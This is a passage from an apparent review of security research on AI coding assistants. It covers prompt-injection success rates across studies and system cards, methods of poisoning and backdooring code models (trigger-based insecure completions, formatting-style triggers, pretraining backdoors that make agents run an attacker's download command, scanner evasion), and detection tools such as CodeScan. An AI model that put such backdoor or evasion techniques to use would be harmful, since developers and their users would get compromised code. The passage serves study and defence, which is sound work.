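The three sources measure different things. MCPSecBench tried 17 types of attack on several platforms, and the "85%+" that the review quotes from it is the share that compromised at least one platform. An attack type that worked on only one platform counts the same as one that worked on all of them. IDEsaster is a collection of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI code editors, which is a count rather than a rate. Only the third source, by Nasr and colleagues, fits the description of adaptive attacks on defences. The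 review's table lists six systems from it that try to detect injected text, with attack success rates from 78% to 93%, three of them above 85%.

The review is also unreliable on details. It gives AIShellJack's highest success rate as 84%, for sending data out, and its lowest as 41%, for gaining lasting access to the machine. In Liu and colleagues' results, those two rates come from different combinations of editor, model and codebase, and sending data out was the least successful category in Cursor's automatic mode. The number of attack techniques is 42 in the review's abstract but 31 in its introduction.

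Pooling studies like these can show that a weakness is widespread. Different teams, using different methods on different products, all got injected instructions to work, so the problem is not limited to one editor. But the pooled number cannot be used to estimate the chance that an attack on a particular developer will succeed, because some studies report the share of attack types that worked and others report the share of attempts. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, which raises any average of published results.

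### Developers' own tests of recent models

Model developers now publish injection success rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. These rates are much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded against the model in the company's internal test, compared with 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from evaluations built around GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks automatically. OpenAI also used an automated attacker of this kind to train Astra, so the test attacks were similar to those in its training.

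An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the same model with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. It measured the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would make the agent take a harmful action, such as stealing or destroying data. With safeguards on, that chance was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI combines coding, computer use and other tools in each figure, so the rate for coding alone could be higher or lower.

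The improvement between the two models is eighteenfold on OpenAI's internal test and roughly threefold on Gray Swan's. The different ways of counting do not explain the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, still less than a fourfold improvement. Astra's training against similar attackers is a plausible reason for the larger gain on the internal test, though the two sets of attacks also differ in other ways.

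Results for one model in a family may not apply to the others. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol let through 2.87% of indirect attacks, more than ten times Astra's rate.

The attacker's skill can matter more than the choice of model. In one experiment, OpenAI gave human testers and GPT-Red the same scenarios and the same target, the older model GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so testing with humans alone would have made the model look fairly safe.

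Anthropic publishes separate figures for coding. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. A stronger set of attacks would also produce the rise from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, so these figures don't show that Opus became easier to attack.

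Anthropic describes a smaller gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 than the fivefold difference suggests. It calls Fable 5 "broadly comparable" to its predecessors on attacks of this kind, and places its coding score between those of Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since updated the model, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the 0.41% applies to an earlier version.

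The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The tasks come from office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so the result is weak evidence about coding tools. PromptArmor also has an interest in finding successful attacks, because it sells protection against them. Still, if other benchmarks record no successes against the model, the *FrontierBreach* result suggests that the attacks in older benchmarks have become too easy to resist.

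Developer and independent tests disagree most sharply on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the model in Claude Code's auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. In August 2026, wunderwuzzi, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tried a targeted attack on the same model in the same mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reports that the attacker's code ran on the machine in 60–80% of attempts, although the task was only to summarise a website.

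The two results are compatible. Trajectory Labs measured how the product handled a varied set of attacks, while wunderwuzzi looked for one attack that worked and then measured how often it succeeded. The second sample was small, so the 60–80% success rate is a rough estimate, but even a few successes show that the risk was not zero. A determined attacker would work much as wunderwuzzi did, discarding the scenarios that fail.

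The table sets out what each of these tests counted.

| Test | One attempt | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, mid-2025 editors | One refactoring job with a hostile rule file | The agent runs a command that resembles the expected one | 41.1–84.1% |
| Isbarov and colleagues, live pipelines | One complete workflow run | A verified change or leak, or a review that misses the planted flaw | 15 of 23 pairings |
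| OpenAI, internal test of GPT-6 Astra | One query with hostile outside content | The agent departs from the user's request | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | Fifteen tries at one scenario | At least one try leads to a harmful action | 8.5% |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Opus 5 | One of ten runs of a scenario | The injection works | 0 of 720 |
| wunderwuzzi, Claude Opus 5 | One run of a single targeted attack | The attacker's code runs on the machine | 60–80% |

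### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a serious risk, because attackers can try again. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. At the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for Astra, that chance would be about 19% over 100 attempts.

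This formula doesn't directly apply to a working developer, because none of these tests measures how many hostile instructions her assistant will meet. The published rates cover only cases where an attack takes place. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes a similar point about OpenAI's earlier figures, which are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

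Real attempts are also not independent. An average success rate of 1% might mean that an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in every scenario, or that it always succeeds in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other 99. In the second case, an attacker who picks a scenario at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. GitInject's results on GitHub resemble the second case, because an attack that failed once failed all five times.

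Most results probably lie between these extremes. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen, which is harder to defend than coding. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed that level by the eighth and come extremely close to 100% by the 200th, so some scenarios must have resisted almost every attempt. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

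A result of zero successes is also less reassuring if the attempts aren't independent. If Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate at about 0.4%. But there were only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the test would be no more informative than 72 attempts, and the limit would rise to about 4%. In their comparison with simulations, Isbarov and colleagues cautiously counted each channel once, however many times they had run it. Similarly, Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a bigger collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

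Dependence between attempts can make them succeed either less or more often than the formula predicts. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can change the next, so her success rate rises as she goes along. For such an attacker, the 63% may be too low.

Dependence between attempts also affects how many developers a single attack harms. When an attacker hides an instruction in a popular package, the attempts on different developers are linked, because the text is the same and many of them use the same model. If the average success rate is 1% and 100 developers install the package, the expected number of victims is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the attempts are closely linked, most attacks harm nobody and a few harm nearly everyone who installed the package.

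## How can a code model be poisoned?

An attacker who poisons a model changes what it has learned, so she does not need to put hostile text in front of a developer's assistant. The harm appears later, in code the model writes for people she may know nothing about. She can use data poisoning or model poisoning, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two differ considerably in techniques and risks.

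### Three points of entry

An attacker can poison a code model by tampering with its pretraining data, its fine-tuning data or its published weights (the numbers that training produces). Most code models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of public text and code. In fine-tuning, its developer trains it further on a smaller collection that teaches a particular job, such as completing Python functions or following instructions. The developer then offers the model as an online service or publishes its weights.

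To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to publish something that a model developer's crawler collects and the developer's filters keep. Developers often filter code by popularity, training on the repositories with the most stars, but this filter is weak. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) found that 600 stars were enough to put a Python repository among the top 5,000, and that online services offered stars for sale.

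In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often poisoned comments that an attacker posts on other people's ordinary web pages would reach training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. When they simulated poisoned comments on those pages, text-extraction software kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open training set. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

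Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. At the 0.13% rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many, which is feasible with automated commenting software. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection might block many of the comments. Their filters also select English prose, so the estimate doesn't apply to code repositories.

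Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach, because companies often assemble it privately. But if a company fine-tunes a public model on code from GitHub, the attacker can again publish files and hope the company picks them. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could also infiltrate the contractors who write training examples, but they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Poisoning a model at this stage helps the attacker because little or no later training follows that might weaken the poison.

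The third option is to take a finished open model, train it further and publish the altered version. The attacker then controls every training example and the training procedure, so she can aim for much more precise behaviour, but she doesn't control whether anyone uses the result. Schuster and colleagues explain why she might hide the harm in the model rather than in the program around it. In an open-source editor plugin, each line of code has a known author and usually a reviewer, who may notice a malicious change. The weights are a file of numbers that changes with every round of training, and projects don't usually track its history.

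A malicious change to the plugin's code is a different attack, because the model stays intact. An assistant can also pick up insecure habits without any change to its model. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) used poisoned benchmarks on agents that rewrite their own instructions to score better, and some learned to switch off a security check on web connections.

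### Poisoning with and without a trigger

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer using Flask, a Python toolkit for building websites, to display a user's profile page. Flask's function for this puts the user's name into a page template and, by default, neutralises any HTML (the code of web pages) that the user typed in place of a name. A poisoned model instead suggests calling the underlying template software directly. The page looks the same, but the HTML is no longer neutralised. Someone who enters a script as a username may now be able to run it in other visitors' browsers, an attack called cross-site scripting, and steal the cookies that keep them logged in.

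The poisoned model may make this suggestion to everyone or only to some people. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to define the difference. Without a trigger, the model suggests the insecure call whenever a developer writes this kind of function. With a trigger, it does so only if her code also contains a feature the attacker chose, and otherwise it suggests the safe function. In both cases the task must involve rendering a web page, so a developer who asks the model to sort a list would not get the insecure call.

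Older papers use "trigger" more broadly, which is confusing. Schuster et al. and Aghakhani et al. call the relevant task itself the trigger, so an attack that has a trigger in their sense may not have one in the narrower sense.

Poisoning without a trigger reaches more victims, but anyone who tests the model on web pages will probably notice. A backdoored model passes such a test, but it can harm only developers whose code contains the trigger. The attacker also has to make sure that the trigger appears. If it is a strange phrase that nobody writes by accident, she has to plant it in the developer's project, and an attacker with that much access could try prompt injection instead. If the trigger occurs naturally, the model may react to it in the wrong places.

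### Three attacks on code completion, 2020–2024

Schuster and colleagues were the first to show that an attacker could poison a code completion model. They tested two systems, one built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and the other on Pythia, a smaller network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They trained the systems to suggest an outdated protocol for secure connections, too few rounds of processing for passwords, and an encryption mode called ECB. ECB encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks remain identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the original.

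In one attack on the GPT-2 system, the chance that ECB was the top suggestion for an encryption mode rose from 0% to 100%. A targeted version raised it from 0% to 73% in one chosen repository, and the system almost never put ECB first anywhere else. In this new kind of targeting, the attacker looks for text typical of one company, project or programmer, such as a copyright line at the top of each file, and trains the model to give bad advice only when that text appears. Schuster and colleagues could do this by adding files to the training data or by altering the model directly.

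Their attack had two limits. The models completed only a short choice, such as the name of a mode, and the poisoned files contained the insecure choice in plain view. A model developer could have found and removed those files with static analysis, which searches code for known flaws without running it.

Aghakhani and colleagues attacked models that write longer completions, and they hid the poison in comments and documentation text, which most static analysis tools skip. In the version they call TrojanPuzzle, the poisoned files never contain the complete insecure call. The model instead learns to take the missing word from the developer's own code.

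The researchers tested the attacks on two models from Salesforce's open CodeGen family, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment on the smaller model, they poisoned 160 of the 80,000 fine-tuning files. They counted a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended flaw, and averaged the results over four kinds of weakness. Poison in plain view succeeded for 41.88% of prompts and poison in comments for 41.25%. TrojanPuzzle, which also leaves out part of the call, succeeded about half as often, for 20.42% of prompts. A developer who looks at only one suggestion would see the flaw less often than these figures suggest.

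The web-page example was the hardest to teach. Aghakhani and colleagues found the insecure call only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, and they suspect the model had hardly seen it before. The easiest flaws to plant were ones that programmers already commit fairly often.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that two simple precautions would defeat these attacks, namely stripping out comments before training and scanning the model's suggestions. Their attack, CodeBreaker, puts the poison back into the working code and uses GPT-4 to rewrite it until scanners no longer detect the flaw. The model learns this disguised version, so its suggestions also get past the scanners.

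CodeBreaker was tested on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, again with 160 poisoned files among 80,000. In the web-page example, after one pass through the data, 178 of 400 suggestions were insecure when the code contained a trigger comment. Undisguised poison produced 154 insecure suggestions, but the scanning tools caught all of them.

The results also show that a good trigger is hard to find. When the trigger was a comment that a developer would be unlikely to write on her own, only 2 of 400 suggestions made without it were insecure. The researchers then used a line that is common in real Flask projects, which produced 157 insecure suggestions with the trigger and 32 without it. Two more passes through the data reduced these to 113 and 10. An attacker doesn't have to plant a natural trigger, but it made the backdoor less precise, and insecure suggestions that appear without the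 trigger make the attack more likely to be noticed.

### A developer's formatting style as the trigger

In *Poison with Style*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues found a trigger that is both natural and fairly precise. Programmers often use automatic formatters, which change the spacing and line breaks in their code but not what it does, and different formatters leave different patterns. The researchers trained models to write insecure code when the developer's existing code had the pattern of one formatter, Yapf, and secure code otherwise. The developer's own formatter supplies the trigger each time she saves a file, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything in the project.

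The attack therefore has a two-part objective. The attacker wants insecure output when the trigger style is present and secure output when it is absent, and she looks for the model *m* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Pr[*V*(*m*(*x*)) = 1 | *x* ∈ *S*] + Pr[*V*(*m*(*x*)) = 0 | *x* ∉ *S*]

Here *x* is the code the developer has written so far, *S* is the set of all code in the trigger style, and *V* is a check that returns 1 if the completed code contains the chosen weakness and 0 if it doesn't. The highest possible score is 2. A model unaffected by style scores exactly 1, however insecure its code is, because any gain in one half of the sum is an equal loss in the other. The score minus 1 is the gap between the rates of insecure code with and without the trigger style, so it measures how selective the backdoor is. The formula doesn't measure whether the code is useful, so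 the researchers had to measure that separately.

The main target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters that led a ranking of open coding models in May 2025. The researchers trained a separate poisoned copy for each of five weaknesses. They tested the copies on artificial programs like those in the training data, on real programs that do the relevant kind of task, and on 1,000 real programs chosen at random. The table shows the share of completions that contained the weakness.

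| Weakness | Trigger, artificial programs | Trigger, relevant real programs | Trigger, random real programs | No trigger, relevant real programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Access to files outside a folder | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| Injected system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 3.6% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 9.5% |
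| Injected database commands | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The 95% figure for missing input checks in the paper's abstract comes from the artificial programs. On relevant real programs, the copy for missing input checks scores about 1.85 out of 2 (0.909 + 0.942) on the attacker's objective, compared with about 1.34 for the copy for database commands. The 83.2% for cross-site scripting in random programs may overstate how useful the attack is. The original model produced no such code in those programs, so many of the insecure completions might look out of place to the developer.

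The results are an imperfect measure of real danger. In the main tests, the code without the trigger was not formatted, so the low rates in the last column don't show how the model would treat code from a rival formatter. The researchers also used the same scanner, CodeQL, to select the insecure training examples and to judge the output. A developer could therefore have caught every success in the table by running CodeQL, which is not true of CodeBreaker's disguised flaws. But asking the model in the prompt to avoid the weakness did not help, and the rate for missing input checks stayed at 94.9%.

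The poisoned copies remained good at ordinary programming. The abstract says the input-check copy lost less than 5% on two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but in the detailed results its score fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP. Across all five copies, the losses range from 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Everyday users might not notice a loss of this size, but it would show up in a benchmark comparison with the original model.

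Tran and colleagues also poisoned three other open models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. That model's code was insecure more often when it was in the trigger style, by an average of 60 percentage points. The method therefore isn't specific to one model.

The altered model can harm a developer only if she or the maker of her tool adopts it. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure and well suited to tidy code. The developer then has to connect it to her editor through a plugin that accepts outside models. Someone who uses Claude Code with Anthropic's own models never loads a stranger's weights, so they cannot be attacked this way. Even a developer who prefers open models needs a reason to choose an unknown publisher's copy over the original, which performs better.

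The developer also has to use the right formatter for the attack to work. The researchers found that 68 of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub enforce a formatting style on contributions, which makes style a plausible trigger. But that figure covers every style, and each poisoned copy responds to a particular one. Attackers can improve their odds by studying the public code of the developers they want to target.

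### How many poisoned documents are enough?

An attacker who poisons public training data can't choose the training procedure or the amount of clean data, so the number of poisoned documents she needs matters much more to her. Researchers used to express this number as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If the required share is fixed, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and the attacker has to produce proportionally more poisoned documents.

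Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and the others received half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 documents did not reliably produce it in any model.

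Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was less than a twentieth as large. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean data.

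The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The result was similar when they taught another model to switch from English to German.

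This does not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, because the output doesn't have to depend on anything in the prompt except the trigger. An insecure suggestion has to fit the developer's variables and libraries, do what she asked, and look reasonable to her. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish.

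The researchers also did not examine whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it immediately after pretraining, whereas a model usually needs fine-tuning before anyone can reliably test the security of its code. In the experiment with German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

In the CodeGen studies, researchers used just 160 files to make models suggest insecure code, but they added the files in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, and the models were tiny by current standards. Even under these conditions, the attacks in Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiment failed, on average, on more than half of the prompts, with ten suggestions for each. The number of documents may matter less to an attacker than access to the training data. Anthropic argues that an attacker's biggest problem is getting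 any particular document included, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, including a small amount of poisoned data. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through three further stages of training, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, one memorised command would let them do almost anything the developer's account allows.

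In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing the name of a particular AI company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker needs no access to those machines. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of test prompts. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

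The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The researchers defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. They counted commands that the agent wrote, and an automated judge rated nearly all of them executable.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents in this experiment, 2,000 times the number that sufficed for gibberish. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full amount in the same series. This suggests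 that a harmful command takes much more poison than gibberish does, although each result comes from a single training run.

Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose steadily with agent size, from 13.1% in the smallest to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues had found the opposite trend three months earlier, when they planted preferences between rival brands, such as two car makers, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

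The two studies differ in many ways, including model size and the style of the poisoned text, and neither explains the other's result. One plausible explanation is that a preference between brands affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning reshapes, while a command tied to a rare situation may never come up in clean training, so nothing corrects it. If so, a trigger helps a backdoor survive as well as stay hidden, and the more worrying trend is the one that applies to coding agents. But the largest model in either study has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial coding tools.

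Hu and colleagues planted a string that the agent only had to reproduce. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could produce an agent that writes subtle flaws to suit each project it works on. Tran and colleagues' models do write insecure code that suits its surroundings, but this attack works only if the attacker controls a model's final training and somebody then installs it.

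## Can poisoning be detected, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

Developers usually judge a coding model by how well its code works, but they learn very little from this about whether somebody has poisoned the model. Researchers have built scanners that look for poisoning directly, and the best scanners find most of the models that researchers have poisoned. It is much harder to establish whether attackers have poisoned any model that developers use.

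### Why ordinary tests miss a poisoned model

Coding benchmarks run a model's programs and check the results. A web page with a cross-site scripting flaw still displays correctly, so it passes. A backdoor is even harder to catch because the benchmark's tasks are unlikely to contain its trigger. A developer who noticed the small drop in benchmark scores that Tran and colleagues measured might still blame it on careless training.

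Checks on the training data can fail too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained small models to summarise code. Code summaries matter for security because a backdoored model could describe a dangerous change as harmless to a reviewer. Poisoning 20 of 454,451 training examples was enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers tried spectral signatures, a common defence that looks for statistically unusual training examples, and it removed none of the 20. The defence works better when more of the examples are poisoned.

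Even if a tester notices insecure code from a poisoned model, such as an insecure database query, it looks like an honest mistake because ordinary models often produce the same thing. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study that gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which security mattered. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable, although nobody had deliberately poisoned Copilot for the test.

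### How CodeScan works

At Visa's research arm, Yan and colleagues developed CodeScan, which scans coding models for poisoning. They published it at the security conference CCS in 2026. A model writes one token at a time, and poisoning teaches it to follow the opening of the insecure code with the rest. If a tester supplies the opening token, the model therefore tends to complete the insecure code even without the trigger. The tester doesn't know which token that is, so CodeScan tries one after another.

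The tester chooses a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and collects 20 harmless tasks in which it could arise. Each task is a piece of code that stops just before the security-sensitive part, and the model normally completes it safely. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each task and records the model's answers.

CodeScan then compares the answers line by line. A parser turns each line into a tree that represents its grammar, and CodeScan replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that open different files in the same way count as identical. With the default settings, a structure stands out if more than five answers share it and it is at least twice as common as the next most common structure. If 14 answers share one structure and three share another, CodeScan keeps the group of 14 and moves on to the next line.

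When no structure stands out this clearly, CodeScan measures how evenly the answers are spread, using a quantity called entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. With *K* groups, entropy is highest, at log₂ *K*, when all the groups are the same size. Groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 answers have 99% of the maximum entropy, which is above the 85% threshold, so CodeScan stops and keeps only the lines the answers shared up to that point. Groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1 have 73%, which is below the threshold, so CodeScan follows the two largest groups.

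Recurring code is often harmless, so the last step is a security check. CodeScan reconstructs the most common version of the recurring code and uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether it contains the chosen weakness. If the code does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the tester the code. Otherwise it tries the next token.

### How well CodeScan works

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. They had poisoned 90 of these, and the other 27 were clean. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the largest had 34 billion. They report more than 97% accuracy and an average F1 score of about 0.98.

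An F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of poisoned models that the scanner finds. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect scanner scores 1. In this study, an alarm counted as correct only if the reconstructed code contained the planted weakness. For cross-site scripting, CodeScan flagged all 30 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models and reconstructed the right code for 28. Precision was therefore 0.93, recall was 1, and the F1 score was 0.97.

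This score leaves out the clean models. CodeScan raised false alarms on 7.4% of those, averaged over three weaknesses, which would be a problem on a site where nearly all models are clean. If 10 out of 1,000 models were poisoned and CodeScan found them all, it would also wrongly flag about 73 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. The 7.4% is a rough estimate from a small number of clean models, but scanning for more weaknesses would produce more false alarms.

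Much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the language model that does the security check. When the researchers skipped the structural comparison and sent all the answers to GPT-5 mini, it found the poisoned models almost as reliably, but the average scan took nearly three hours instead of one and the false-alarm rate rose to 11.1%. The choice of language model matters more than the structural comparison. On insecure code rewritten to evade GPT-4, as in the CodeBreaker attack, GPT-4 recognised the weakness in 23% of samples even when the researchers told it which weakness to look for, while GPT-5 mini recognised it in 98%. An attacker with a newer model might be able to evade detection again, although CodeScan did find the planted code in one model where GPT-5 had rewritten that code to evade its own detection.

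CodeScan's main limitation is that the tester must name the weakness in advance. If an attacker has trained a model to mishandle uploaded files, a scan for cross-site scripting will miss the poisoning. Yan and colleagues argue that security teams always concentrate on a few serious weaknesses, and that poisoning attacks usually aim at well-known ones. That is reasonable, but their main tests covered only three weaknesses, and a supplementary test covered two more.

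An attacker who knows about CodeScan could try to evade it by using less poison, but in the researchers' tests CodeScan detected the planted code even when there was so little poison that the attack rarely worked. Teaching one model three versions of the same flaw was slightly more effective, but CodeScan still found two of them, which was enough to flag the model. The main tests did not include models like those of Tran and colleagues, which learn to respond to a formatting style by writing a type of weakness in many forms.

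### Why BAIT does poorly on code

The idea of trying every opening token comes from BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models. Shen, Cheng and colleagues proved in *BAIT* that, under certain assumptions, a backdoored model given the first token of its planted answer will produce the following tokens with high probability. BAIT therefore looks for a token after which the model gives the same answer to many unrelated prompts. On 153 general models, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, which means it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

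BAIT compares the exact tokens of the answers, which works badly for code. A poisoned model may write the same insecure structure every time but with different file and variable names, so the answers don't match and BAIT misses the attack. BAIT can also flag a clean model as poisoned, because programmers write many harmless things in a fixed way. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the task.

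To measure how much this matters, Yan and colleagues gave both scanners the correct opening token. BAIT then reconstructed the insecure code for 36 of 84 poisoned models, and CodeScan for 82. In full scans, BAIT also flagged 70% of the clean models. Adding GPT-5 mini's security check to BAIT eliminated the false alarms, but BAIT then correctly identified no more than 30% of the poisoned models for any weakness. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, so they were testing a rival scanner, though they chose thresholds that suited BAIT. Shen and colleagues designed BAIT mainly for backdoors that always produce the same text, and insecure code is rarely identical each time.

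### Searching for the trigger

Researchers at Microsoft have tried to find the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned training examples. When such a model receives only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often repeats whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

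The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, picks out recurring strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger usually makes the model's output more predictable and reduces the influence of the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether the best candidates change the model's behaviour, which for code means at least doubling the rate of insecure answers.

This method found five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code and 36 of 41 with a backdoor for a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate for code. All the triggers were fixed phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can depend on context instead. The scanner could not pick out a formatting style, for example, because it is not a string. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds only to the length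 of the input, and BAIT failed to detect it. If the attacker used no trigger, Microsoft's scanner has nothing to find, but CodeScan may still work.

### Do developers notice insecure suggestions?

If testing and scanning both fail, the developer may still reject the insecure code when she sees it. Oh and colleagues tested this with 30 professional developers from three companies, who averaged ten years of programming experience. Twelve worked in cybersecurity. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, look up student records in a database, and find the internet address for a domain name.

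Ten developers used a tool that wrote code from a description in English, ten used a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a model that the researchers had poisoned without telling the participants. The table shows how many developers wrote insecure code and, in brackets, how many did so by accepting a poisoned suggestion. One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

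| Weakness | Tool that writes code from a description | Tool that completes code | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Injectable database query | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Injectable system command | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

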